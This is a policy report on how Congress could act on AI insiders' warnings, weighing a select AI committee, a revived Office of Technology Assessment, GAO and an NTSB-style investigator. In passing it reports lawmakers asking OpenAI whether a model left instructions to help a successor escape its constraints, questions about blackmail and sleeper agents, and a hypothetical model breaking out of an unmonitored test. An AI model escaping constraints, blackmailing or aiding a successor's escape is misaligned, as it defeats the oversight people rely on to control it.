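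The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Sarbanes-Oxley passed despite opposition from a powerful industry, but only after a second scandal. All three state AI laws passed after their sponsors removed or softened provisions that companies disliked, while SB 1047 failed with those provisions still in it. This fits the evidence from Congress that lobbying changes what bills contain.

Every bill in the table had a committee in charge. The useful difference between the laws and the stalled bills is whether that committee, or someone else, had to produce something by a certain date. Parliament gave its joint committee a deadline, after which the government was expected to reply. Newsom's experts had to give him a report. No one had to produce anything after Saunders testified to the Senate or after the HELP Committee received the whistleblower bill.

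### What these cases can and cannot show

This section covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often similar evidence leads to law, or whether the conditions these laws shared are enough. Legislatures have heard from many insiders, now forgotten, whose disclosures led to no action. Some of them probably also had a bill, a deadline and a sympathetic committee chair. SB 1047 had strong support from insiders and majorities in both chambers, and still did not become law.

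There are also too few cases to separate the causes. If five conditions mattered (an existing bill, a useful deadline, a disaster, a committee with a task, and industry support), and each was either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. Eight laws can cover at most a quarter of them. Several of the cases are not independent either. Illinois and New York borrowed from California, and Haugen gave much the same evidence in London and Brussels two weeks apart.

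A few cases can still show that a condition is not necessary for passing a law. California passed SB 53 without a catastrophe, so legislators do not have to wait for one. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley against the accounting industry's wishes, so a bill does not need the industry's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the laws of New York and Illinois passed without a notable insider. Nor does a bill have to exist before the disclosure, because the USA FREEDOM Act was introduced almost five months after Snowden's first one.

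Estimating how much each condition helps is much harder. A better study would list every insider who brought evidence about a company to Congress over, say, twenty years, and record which of these conditions held before anyone knew the outcome. It could then compare the disclosures that led to laws with those that did not.

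## Would a standing or select committee on AI help?

A committee on AI could help Congress investigate disclosures and track them after a hearing. It would do less for stalled bills, because existing committees rarely give up their power to send bills to the floor, and a new committee could not make party leaders hold a vote. Lawmakers and a think tank proposed several versions in autumn 2026, but neither chamber had created one by early December.

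### The proposals

In September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's party leaders to create an AI select committee, a panel devoted to one subject, at the start of the next Congress. According to his office's statement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wants the committee to have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. It would hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy.

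Insiders' warnings prompted the request. Gallego's office cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a statement by Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of destroying humanity within a decade.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called that month for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

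The idea then became part of a contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, suggesting that Democrats "consider" a select committee to complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also argued that it would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which is a poor argument for attracting Republican votes.

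Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee, with members from both chambers, to develop bipartisan legislation. He would also give existing committees a stronger oversight role (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for a joint select committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) because it considers automated AI research an urgent danger.

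In the House, Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu are leading a push for a select committee with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, was reportedly open to it, LaCasse wrote in September.

| Proposal | Type | Subpoena power | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Senate select committee | Yes | Hold hearings and recommend legislation |
| Luján | Senate select committee | Unclear | Coordinate AI policy |
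| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Unclear | Complement existing committees |
| Van Hollen | Joint committee | Unclear | Develop bipartisan legislation |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee | Unclear | Address automated AI research |
| Foster and Lieu | House select committee | Yes | Unclear |

None of these is a plan for a standing committee, which would be permanent and have its own jurisdiction.

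The House could create a select committee by a simple majority when it adopts its rules in January. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster a resolution to create one. Democrats expect to hold at most 56 seats, so they might need four Republicans to end debate. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee, but the president does not need to sign if they use a concurrent resolution.

Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly on AI on November 20, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Three days later, Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the senator was preparing comprehensive legislation with the incoming committee chairs, but did not commit him to a new committee. By one count Giella cited, 16 senators supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, while about 31 had not taken a clear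 public position.

### What powers would it need?

An AI committee would help a stalled bill most if it had the power to send bills to the floor. It could then hold the markup itself instead of waiting for another committee's chair to schedule one, although the majority's leaders would still decide whether the chamber voted.

Congress would also have to define the new committee's jurisdiction carefully. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act might still go to the HELP Committee as an employment bill unless the Senate explicitly assigned protections for AI workers to the new committee.

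For investigations, the rules for issuing subpoenas may matter more than whether the committee has subpoena power. Gallego wants leaders from both parties. Requiring both to approve every subpoena would let either protect a company by refusing. If either could act alone, the minority could demand documents for the first time, but companies might face two competing investigations. The Senate could instead let the chair issue a subpoena after notifying the other party, as the Homeland Security Committee does.

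The committee would need technical staff to decide what to demand and to understand the answers. Some of these staff would also need security clearances, for example to read intelligence about a foreign government's attempt to steal a model. A clearance would not give them access to company records such as OpenAI's test logs.

A committee's lifespan matters because an investigation can easily outlast a Congress. Saunders, for example, testified less than four months before a Congress ended. A House select committee normally expires with the Congress that created it, so a new majority can end its work by not re-establishing it.

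A duty to receive and track disclosures would address the lack of follow-up most directly. None of Gallego's announcement, Hickenlooper's letter, or Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan mentions one. It is unclear whether the other proposals include one. Gallego's omission is surprising because he cited an insider's warning as a reason for the committee.

Such a duty could be fairly simple. The committee would log each disclosure, decide by a deadline whether to pursue it, record the company's reply, and pass the file to its successor. It could publish the number of open cases and list overdue company replies without identifying its sources.

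A committee can easily set up a way to receive disclosures. The website of the House Science Committee Democrats, who published *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026), already has a page for science and technology whistleblowers, but having a page does not oblige anyone to report what happened to a disclosure.

### What earlier committees achieved

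Congress has tried most of these designs before.

| Body | Years | Could send bills to the floor? | Subpoenas | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1946–1977 | Yes, in both chambers | Yes | Laws that created and promoted civilian nuclear power |
| Intelligence committees | Since 1976 (Senate) and 1977 (House) | Yes | Yes | Yearly intelligence bills and continuing oversight |
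| House climate committee | 2007–2011 | No | Yes | Hearings and reports |
| House modernization committee | 2019–2023 | No | Never used any | 202 recommendations |
| House committee on China | Since 2023 | No | Yes | The bill that became the TikTok law |
| Senate AI forums | 2023 | No | No | A policy roadmap |
| House AI task force | 2024 | No | No | 89 recommendations |

#### Atomic energy: a powerful committee and its industry

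The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the most powerful of these bodies, had nine members from each chamber and controlled nearly all legislation on the subject. It could report the same bill to the House and the Senate, and its members then usually negotiated any differences between the chambers. That would help with a bill like the Kids Online Safety Act, on which two committees have taken different approaches.

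The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the committee didn't have to wait for an insider to tell it what to ask for.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its power partly to build the nuclear power industry. It produced the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped their liability for accidents. These laws led to a new source of electricity for the country, but they also gave the committee a stake in the industry's success.

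John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a commission-funded laboratory, argued in 1969 that the government should cut its limit on public radiation exposure at least tenfold. That November, Gofman presented the case to a Senate pollution subcommittee outside the joint committee's control. The joint committee held its own hearings soon afterward. The commission later proposed much stricter limits on releases from reactors, although other scientists and the public were also pressing it.

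The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as a leading example of their theory of sudden policy change. Its critics made progress when they could take the subject to courts, states and other committees. By 1977 the joint committee had lost enough support that the House removed its power over bills, and Congress abolished it later that year. An AI committee with sole control might move bills faster, but an insider would have nowhere else in Congress to go if the committee's chair was not interested.

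The comparison with AI is limited because private companies build frontier AI, whereas the government owned the early nuclear program and could order the commission to share information. Congress would have to pass a law to give an AI committee a similar right.

#### Intelligence: a duty to pass complaints on

The Senate Intelligence Committee grew out of a disclosure. In December 1974, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. Five weeks later, the Senate created a temporary committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate. It interviewed about 800 people and published its final report in April 1976. The Senate created the permanent Intelligence Committee the next month, and in 1978 Congress began requiring court orders for some domestic surveillance.

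The Senate addressed competition over jurisdiction by reserving seats on the new committee for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. The new committee can report bills, but some must also go to another committee. An AI committee could use the same arrangement with Commerce, Judiciary and HELP.

Something close to a duty to track disclosures also exists for the intelligence committees, though it falls on the executive branch. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the committees.

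In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible on the fourteenth day, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress by the one-week deadline. The inspector general told the House committee that a complaint existed, and the committee received the text on September 25, about three weeks late. The missed deadline helped the committee discover that something was missing. Congress had no comparable signal when OpenAI left its employees' warnings out of its August 2026 letter.

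An AI committee that worked mainly behind closed doors could be unable to tell the public about its concerns if they involved companies' trade secrets. The intelligence committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records years before Snowden disclosed it, and some members objected, but classification rules prevented them from telling the public what they objected to.

#### Climate and China: no bills of their own

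In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House committee on energy independence and global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The House created the committee, with Edward Markey as chair, but did not give it the power to report bills.

The committee held dozens of hearings and kept attention on climate change. In April 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents about whether greenhouse gases endangered the public, which shows that a select committee can pursue an agency's internal findings. But the major climate bill that Markey helped write in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce. It passed the House 219 to 212 but never got a vote in the Senate. Republicans let the committee expire when they took control of the House in 2011.

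The House committee on competition with China cannot report bills either, but its leaders wrote one that became law in 50 days. Mike Gallagher, its Republican chair, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, introduced the TikTok bill on March 5, 2024. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it two days later.

The two committees had similar powers. The TikTok bill moved faster because House leaders and the chair of Energy and Commerce wanted it, and the leaders attached it to a foreign aid package that the Senate also wanted to pass. Without such support, an AI select committee's bills would have to wait like any other bills.

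The House Select Committee on the CCP already does some of the work that an AI committee would do. At its June 2025 hearing, Neal Dunn asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about blackmail and sleeper agents (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). But the committee's subject is competition with China, so it has little reason to spend months on a safety complaint about an American company.

#### Modernization: keeping track of recommendations

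The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress offers the best model for follow-up. It had six members from each party and needed a two-thirds vote to adopt a recommendation. Between 2019 and the start of 2023 it made 202 recommendations on subjects such as staff pay, technology and scheduling. It also published updates on the House's progress in carrying them out.

When the committee ended, the House gave its work to a subcommittee of the House Administration Committee. Almost three years later, Noveck (2025) testified there and urged the subcommittee to begin with the committee's recommendations 174 and 176, which proposed studying online platforms for public comments on legislation and evidence for committees.

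A numbered list would be just as useful for disclosures. A new chair could see, for example, that the committee had asked OpenAI for certain logs and never received them. But the modernization committee had an easier task, because the House could carry out many of its recommendations without the Senate, the president or a private company.

#### The AI forums and task force

In 2023, Schumer tried to avoid a turf dispute by working with three other senators and asking every committee to contribute. In July he predicted a legislative package would be ready within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The group held nine closed forums that autumn with more than 150 executives, researchers, labor leaders and others. Senators could attend, but at the first forum they could not question the speakers directly.

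The forums produced a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, which called for at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*). The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, left most of the legislation to existing committees without setting a deadline. They hoped the committees would keep consulting outside experts.

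By November 2024, committees in both chambers had approved bills to establish in law the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), according to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024). Some Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad, and the bills died when that Congress ended. The forums had helped senators learn about AI but gave nobody the authority to finish a bill.

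The House task force had a similar result. It had 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favored an incremental approach in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

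The task force then disbanded. Obernolte later wrote the Great American AI Act, so some of the expertise survived. But the group's Democrats moved into a party commission that Jeffries launched in December 2025. According to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (Office of Representative Lofgren, 2025), the commission would work with existing committees, and its co-chairs would include Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce. The commission kept two powerful committees involved but left out the Republicans.

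### Would other committees cooperate?

A new committee could threaten the influence of members who already oversee part of AI policy. LaCasse identified getting these members' support as a possible obstacle to the House proposal. Pallone, who is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, objected in 2018 when Democrats wanted to bring back a climate committee.

The current division of work is confusing, though. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls and the office that enforces them, while House Energy and Commerce oversees the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. If an insider reported that a company had let a foreign buyer obtain restricted chips and then lied to customers about its security, several committees could claim the case.

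Congress had a similar problem in November 2026, after reports raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with export law. House Republicans were considering subpoenaing its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Eight days later, Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the company and the Commerce Department for separate briefings, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*.

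A committee with a clear subject would not necessarily solve this. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* that Republicans excluded the House Intelligence Committee from a briefing with Huang, which angered the committee's Democrats. If party leaders can exclude a committee that has existed for almost 50 years and handles espionage, they can also exclude a new AI committee.

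Even a standing committee may not consolidate oversight. The House created a select committee on homeland security in 2003 and made it permanent in 2005, after the 9/11 Commission complained that the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. A decade later, the department answered to about 100, because the other committees had kept much of their jurisdiction.

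Congress could reduce resistance to an AI committee by letting it investigate and receive disclosures while existing committees keep their authority over bills. This would be a reasonable compromise for an insider who needs someone to check a claim. It would not speed up a bill waiting in the HELP Committee, so advocates who want faster legislation would have to push for the AI committee to have authority over bills too.

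### Would setting it up waste time?

Any new committee needs members, staff, rules and office space. The climate committee held its first hearing in April 2007, about three and a half months into that Congress. The China committee held its first hearing in 2023, about seven weeks after its creation. At that pace, an AI committee would take 7 to 15 percent of a two-year Congress to reach its first hearing.

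Security work can take longer. The Church committee began in January 1975 but did not hold its first public hearing until September. It had to hire investigators and negotiate access to secret files. An AI committee might have to negotiate similar access with companies.

The delay in setting up a new committee matters more if AI research is about to become automated, but existing committees could investigate while the new one hired staff. On November 12, Lofgren told agencies, companies and individuals connected to the Science Committee's oversight to preserve their records. Her instruction cannot force a company to hand anything over, but it makes deleting evidence before Democrats gain subpoena power harder to excuse.

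A committee would lose less time if it spent its first months receiving documents instead of repeating the introductory hearings Congress held in 2023.

### Could companies capture the committee?

The atomic energy committee shows how overseers can become promoters. An AI committee might face the same pressure, because Gallego also wants it to study how the United States can keep its lead in AI. That is a legitimate goal, but members who measure their success by the industry's growth may be slow to publicize its failures.

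A single committee would also be a convenient target for lobbying and election spending. AI super PACs spread their money across dozens of races in 2026. If a small committee controlled AI legislation, they could spend far more on each member's race.

Term limits would be one protection against members becoming too close to those they oversee. The Senate originally limited service on its Intelligence Committee to eight years for this reason, but dropped the limit in 2004 after critics argued that it forced members out just as they were coming to understand the subject. An AI committee would face the same tradeoff, and expertise is already scarce.

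It would be safer to leave several committees able to investigate. The AI committee could have primary responsibility for a disclosure, but if it missed its deadline, other committees could take the disclosure up. Companies would sometimes have to answer the same questions twice, but that is a smaller problem than one chair being able to bury a serious warning.

### Could existing committees do the same work?

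Much of the problem in 2026 was the Democrats' lack of a majority rather than the lack of a committee. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help a successor escape its constraints. They also wanted AI companies' chief executives to testify under oath, but needed Speaker Johnson's cooperation, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026).

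Democrats take over the committees and their subpoena powers on January 3. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised into AI companies, data centers, chips and other subjects. Existing committees have the staff and jurisdiction to begin most of this work immediately, so Schumer's plan to work through the incoming chairs could produce a bill sooner than a select committee could.

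But existing committees had these powers before 2026, and no one was required to use them to check Saunders's claim. Democratic chairs with a long list of investigations may also drop less prominent cases.

The chambers could fix this without creating a committee by requiring each existing committee to log disclosures, set deadlines for a decision and pass open cases to its successor. This would avoid most of the turf dispute and take little time to set up. But an AI complaint would still be divided among committees with different staff and priorities, and a select committee would be more useful for that problem.

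The case for a select committee is therefore stronger for investigations than for legislation. An AI committee might have gotten Grassley's whistleblower bill to a markup if it had jurisdiction over it. It would not have settled the preemption dispute that divided supporters of the FRONTIER Act, or given the Kids Online Safety Act a House floor vote in 2024.

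## Would a permanent technical office or investigator help?

A permanent technical office could tell Congress what an insider's claim means and which records would test it. Finding out whether the claim is true would usually require an investigator with a legal right to those records. Congress had a technical office until 1995 and could reopen it by funding it, but has never created an investigator for AI. Experts rather than legislators would run either body day to day.

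### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it relied on the executive branch for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA. The board appointed OTA's director for up to six years, and a majority of the board could subpoena witnesses and documents. If all 12 legislators voted, a subpoena needed seven votes, so it needed some support from both parties.

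From the mid-1980s, OTA could employ up to 143 people, and it hired many contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. In all, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications.

A study usually began when a committee chair requested one, though the board and the director could also start studies. OTA's staff defined the question with help from contractors and an advisory panel that included people who disagreed. They then gathered evidence, wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers. The final report set out Congress's options, with the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one. The process could take 18 months or more.

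In 1983, in one of its most influential studies, OTA examined whether polygraphs, or lie detectors, worked. It found some evidence for using them in criminal investigations but very little for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them for screening. Unions had also campaigned against the tests, so the study was not the only influence, but OTA had given Congress an independent assessment of a test whose sellers had an interest in the result.

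Congress did not always follow OTA's advice. In 1984 OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defense could work as promised. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA refused after three outside reviewers commended it. Congress continued to fund the program. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of opposing the program for political reasons and called the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defense.

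### Why did Congress close it?

In 1995, Republicans ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of cuts to Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House panel responsible for that budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other offices could do the same work. Other critics said its reports arrived after members had made their decisions, or that the reports favored liberal policies.

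The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers another explanation, that too few members ever used the office. OTA started badly. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. According to the Federation, these changes earned OTA trust but did not make enough members feel they needed it.

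The two explanations are compatible. Committee chairs controlled most requests, so a typical member had little reason to defend OTA when its budget came up for a vote. A new office could have the same problem if it served only the members who already cared about AI.

### The current attempt to reopen it

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It could restart the office by funding it and appointing a new board, but it has repeatedly declined. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025. That amount is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, even before counting inflation since 2019.

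Supporters have also tried to modernize the law. Their 2019 bill had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). It died in committee, and later versions got no further.

Five House members introduced the latest bill on October 29, 2026, about two months before the end of this Congress. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the effort, and Jay Obernolte is the only Republican sponsor. The bill specifies no funding.

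An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows how the sponsors hoped to broaden OTA's support. Any member could have requested a study, and the office would have tried to do an equal number of studies for each party. Staff could have briefed members informally without waiting for the board, and the office would have had to publish its completed findings.

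Both versions would let the office hire scientists on leave from universities and industry. This would bring in people who know how AI companies work, but the office would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. For example, someone who planned to return to OpenAI in a year should not judge a complaint about OpenAI.

### Could existing offices do the work?

GAO, Congress's auditing agency, took over part of OTA's role. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

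The team has since become much more productive. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or ongoing assessments since 2019, three of them on generative AI. The team also writes two-page summaries for members who cannot wait for a full study. Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, told senators that the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year.

GAO has a broad legal right to see federal agencies' records, but it usually needs a contract, a grant or a specific law to examine a private company's records. So it could more easily audit how CAISI tested a model than how OpenAI monitored one.

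GAO's team also depends on instructions in yearly spending reports rather than a law of its own. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, would give the team a permanent legal basis. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a separate office for a congressional science and technology adviser. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended such an adviser, along with stronger teams at GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would help committees recruit technical staff and use the research they already receive.

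The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs, while the Congressional Research Service must cover every subject before Congress. A dedicated office could combine quick answers with longer studies. But GAO's team already does some of both, so Congress could probably get much of the benefit sooner by expanding that team.

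Technical offices have lasted longer in Europe. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with donated money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Legislators from both Houses and outside experts sit on its board. Its small staff and visiting researchers interview specialists and publish short, reviewed briefings that do not recommend policies.

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA, dates from 1987. Its members are legislators, who choose the subjects and commission many of the studies from outside researchers. STOA often sets out policy options, much as OTA did.

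Neither body investigates complaints about companies or can force them to hand over records. POST could help committee members question a witness by explaining how developers monitor AI agents, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had monitored a particular test. POST's survival suggests that a modest office can become a normal part of a legislature, but an AI investigator would face more political fights than POST has.

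### What an accident investigator can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transportation accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, partly because the department's own mistakes might have contributed to an accident. The president nominates its five members, and no more than three can belong to one party.

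NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, examine equipment and records, and subpoena evidence. Companies involved in an accident often help gather facts because they know their equipment best, but the NTSB decides the cause and publishes its findings and much of the evidence. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report in court, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. An AI version of that rule could conflict with Senator Hawley's wish to make developers pay for harm, although victims could still use other evidence.

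The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot fine a company or order it to change a product. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt each recommendation fully, partly or not at all, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The secretary must also give a timetable for those the department accepts and reasons for those it refuses. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

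The secretary must also report regularly on what the department has done. FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* explains that if the report doesn't arrive, the congressional committees that oversee transportation find out. These rules don't cover the airlines or manufacturers that also receive recommendations.

The investigation of a Boeing 737 Max shows the strengths and limits of this model. A panel blew off the plane in flight on January 5, 2024. A month later, the NTSB reported that the four bolts that should have held it in place had apparently been missing. In March, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of 25 people on the team that worked on such panels. Boeing provided the names after the hearing, but it could not find records of who had removed the panel. The board reached its final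 conclusions in June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident.

The NTSB could examine the plane and question workers without Boeing's permission, but it could not subpoena a record that Boeing did not have. An AI investigator would therefore need rules that require companies to keep logs of their tests and penalize them for deleting those logs.

### Has anyone tried this for AI?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to the idea in practice, but OpenAI decided which incident METR could examine and how long it could stay.

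The US government tested a similar design in cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email. During the review, after repeated questions from the board, Microsoft corrected its public explanation of how the hackers had probably gotten in.

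That is evidence that expert investigators can accomplish something even when they rely on a company's voluntary cooperation. But the board existed under an executive order, not a law. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members, who never finished their investigation of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

CAISI is also exposed because the Commerce Department created it without a specific law, and the department has already changed its name and mission once. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill is not known to have advanced further.

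The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. For fiscal 2026, it provided up to $10 million. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

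A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would also have to give it the power to demand a company's records. Congress should hesitate before making CAISI the only investigator, because CAISI might have tested the model involved in an incident and missed the problem that caused it.

### One warning under each design

Suppose an employee tells a member of Congress on January 11, 2027 that a company is testing a powerful model without monitoring it. Much of this claim is easy to check with a list of test runs, the monitoring logs for each run, and any messages in which managers decided to go ahead without monitoring. The table compares what could happen next.

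| Design | Who receives the claim | Who can demand the company's records | How long it might take | Who must reply to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened OTA | The office, through a member or committee | OTA's board, by majority vote | Two weeks for a first answer; 18 months or more for a full study | Nobody |
| GAO's technology team | GAO, usually through a committee | GAO, but only in limited cases | Days for advice; often a year for a full report | Federal agencies that receive recommendations, within 180 days |
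| POST or STOA | Neither takes individual complaints | Nobody | Months for a general briefing | Nobody |
| CAISI with a basis in law | CAISI | Nobody, unless Congress adds the power | Depends on the company | Nobody, unless Congress adds a duty |
| AI investigator like the NTSB | The investigator, if its mandate covers warnings | The investigator, by subpoena | About a month for first findings; one to two years for a final report | The responsible agency, within 90 days |

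A reopened OTA would have to answer the member by January 25. By then, its staff could explain what adequate monitoring looks like and list the records to request. They could not say whether the claim was true unless the company cooperated. If the board refused to issue a subpoena, the member would be better informed but would still have to persuade a committee chair to demand the logs.

OTA's staff would also have trouble testing the model themselves. The 1972 law forbids the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to use a contractor or ask CAISI.

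An investigator could demand the logs at once and publish its first findings by mid-February. But the NTSB usually begins investigating after an accident, and in this case nothing has gone wrong yet. An AI investigator with the same limits might have to wait until the model broke out of its test. Congress could avoid that delay by letting the investigator act on a credible warning of serious danger.

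Aviation has a separate system for such warnings. Since 1976 pilots, mechanics and others have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons with the industry. People have less reason to stay silent because NASA has no power to punish them or their employers. But NASA doesn't investigate most individual reports. An AI investigator would need to check the specific claim while keeping its source's name confidential, which would be difficult if only a few people at the company knew about the test.

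The best arrangement for this disclosure would combine a quick technical answer with an investigator's power to get records. GAO's team could provide the technical answer now if a committee asked. Nobody yet has both the duty to investigate and the power to make the company cooperate.

### Can these bodies avoid OTA's problems?

A full OTA study of an AI model could be out of date before it was finished. Short answers and preliminary findings would help. So would continuing work on subjects such as monitoring, which would keep staff from starting from nothing after each disclosure. An investigator should still take longer to reach a final conclusion about the cause of an incident, because a wrong finding in the first month could discredit a real warning or lead to a company being punished unfairly.

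The $6 million that supporters have requested for OTA is small compared with what companies spend on influence. Meta alone spent about that much on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. A full investigator would cost much more. The NTSB employs roughly 400 people and has an annual budget of around $140 million, although it covers every form of transportation. An AI investigator could start smaller, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

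Political attacks are harder to prevent. ArcaMax reports that House lawmakers tried unsuccessfully in 2025 to cut GAO's funding nearly in half. GAO expects to have about 10 percent fewer staff in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024, even if it gets the increase it requested. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. An office inside Congress would be safer from the president but would depend on congressional leaders for money, while an executive agency would face both risks.

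A board with equal numbers from each party would make an office harder to dismiss as partisan, but OTA had one and still closed. Members are more likely to defend an office they use, so the 2023 proposal to let any member request a study may have been the most useful protection in the bill. That provision could also produce far more requests than a $6 million office could handle.

Without access to companies, a technical office might repeat their claims in more authoritative language. Its staff should therefore state what evidence they saw and what the company refused to provide. An investigator would need subpoena power and a quick way to enforce it in court. Because the investigator would handle trade secrets and dangerous technical details, it would also need secure facilities and rules on what to publish.

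Even good advice can go unheeded for decades. After a fatal collision in 1969, the NTSB began urging railroads to adopt systems that stop trains automatically. Congress did not require the technology on major lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020.

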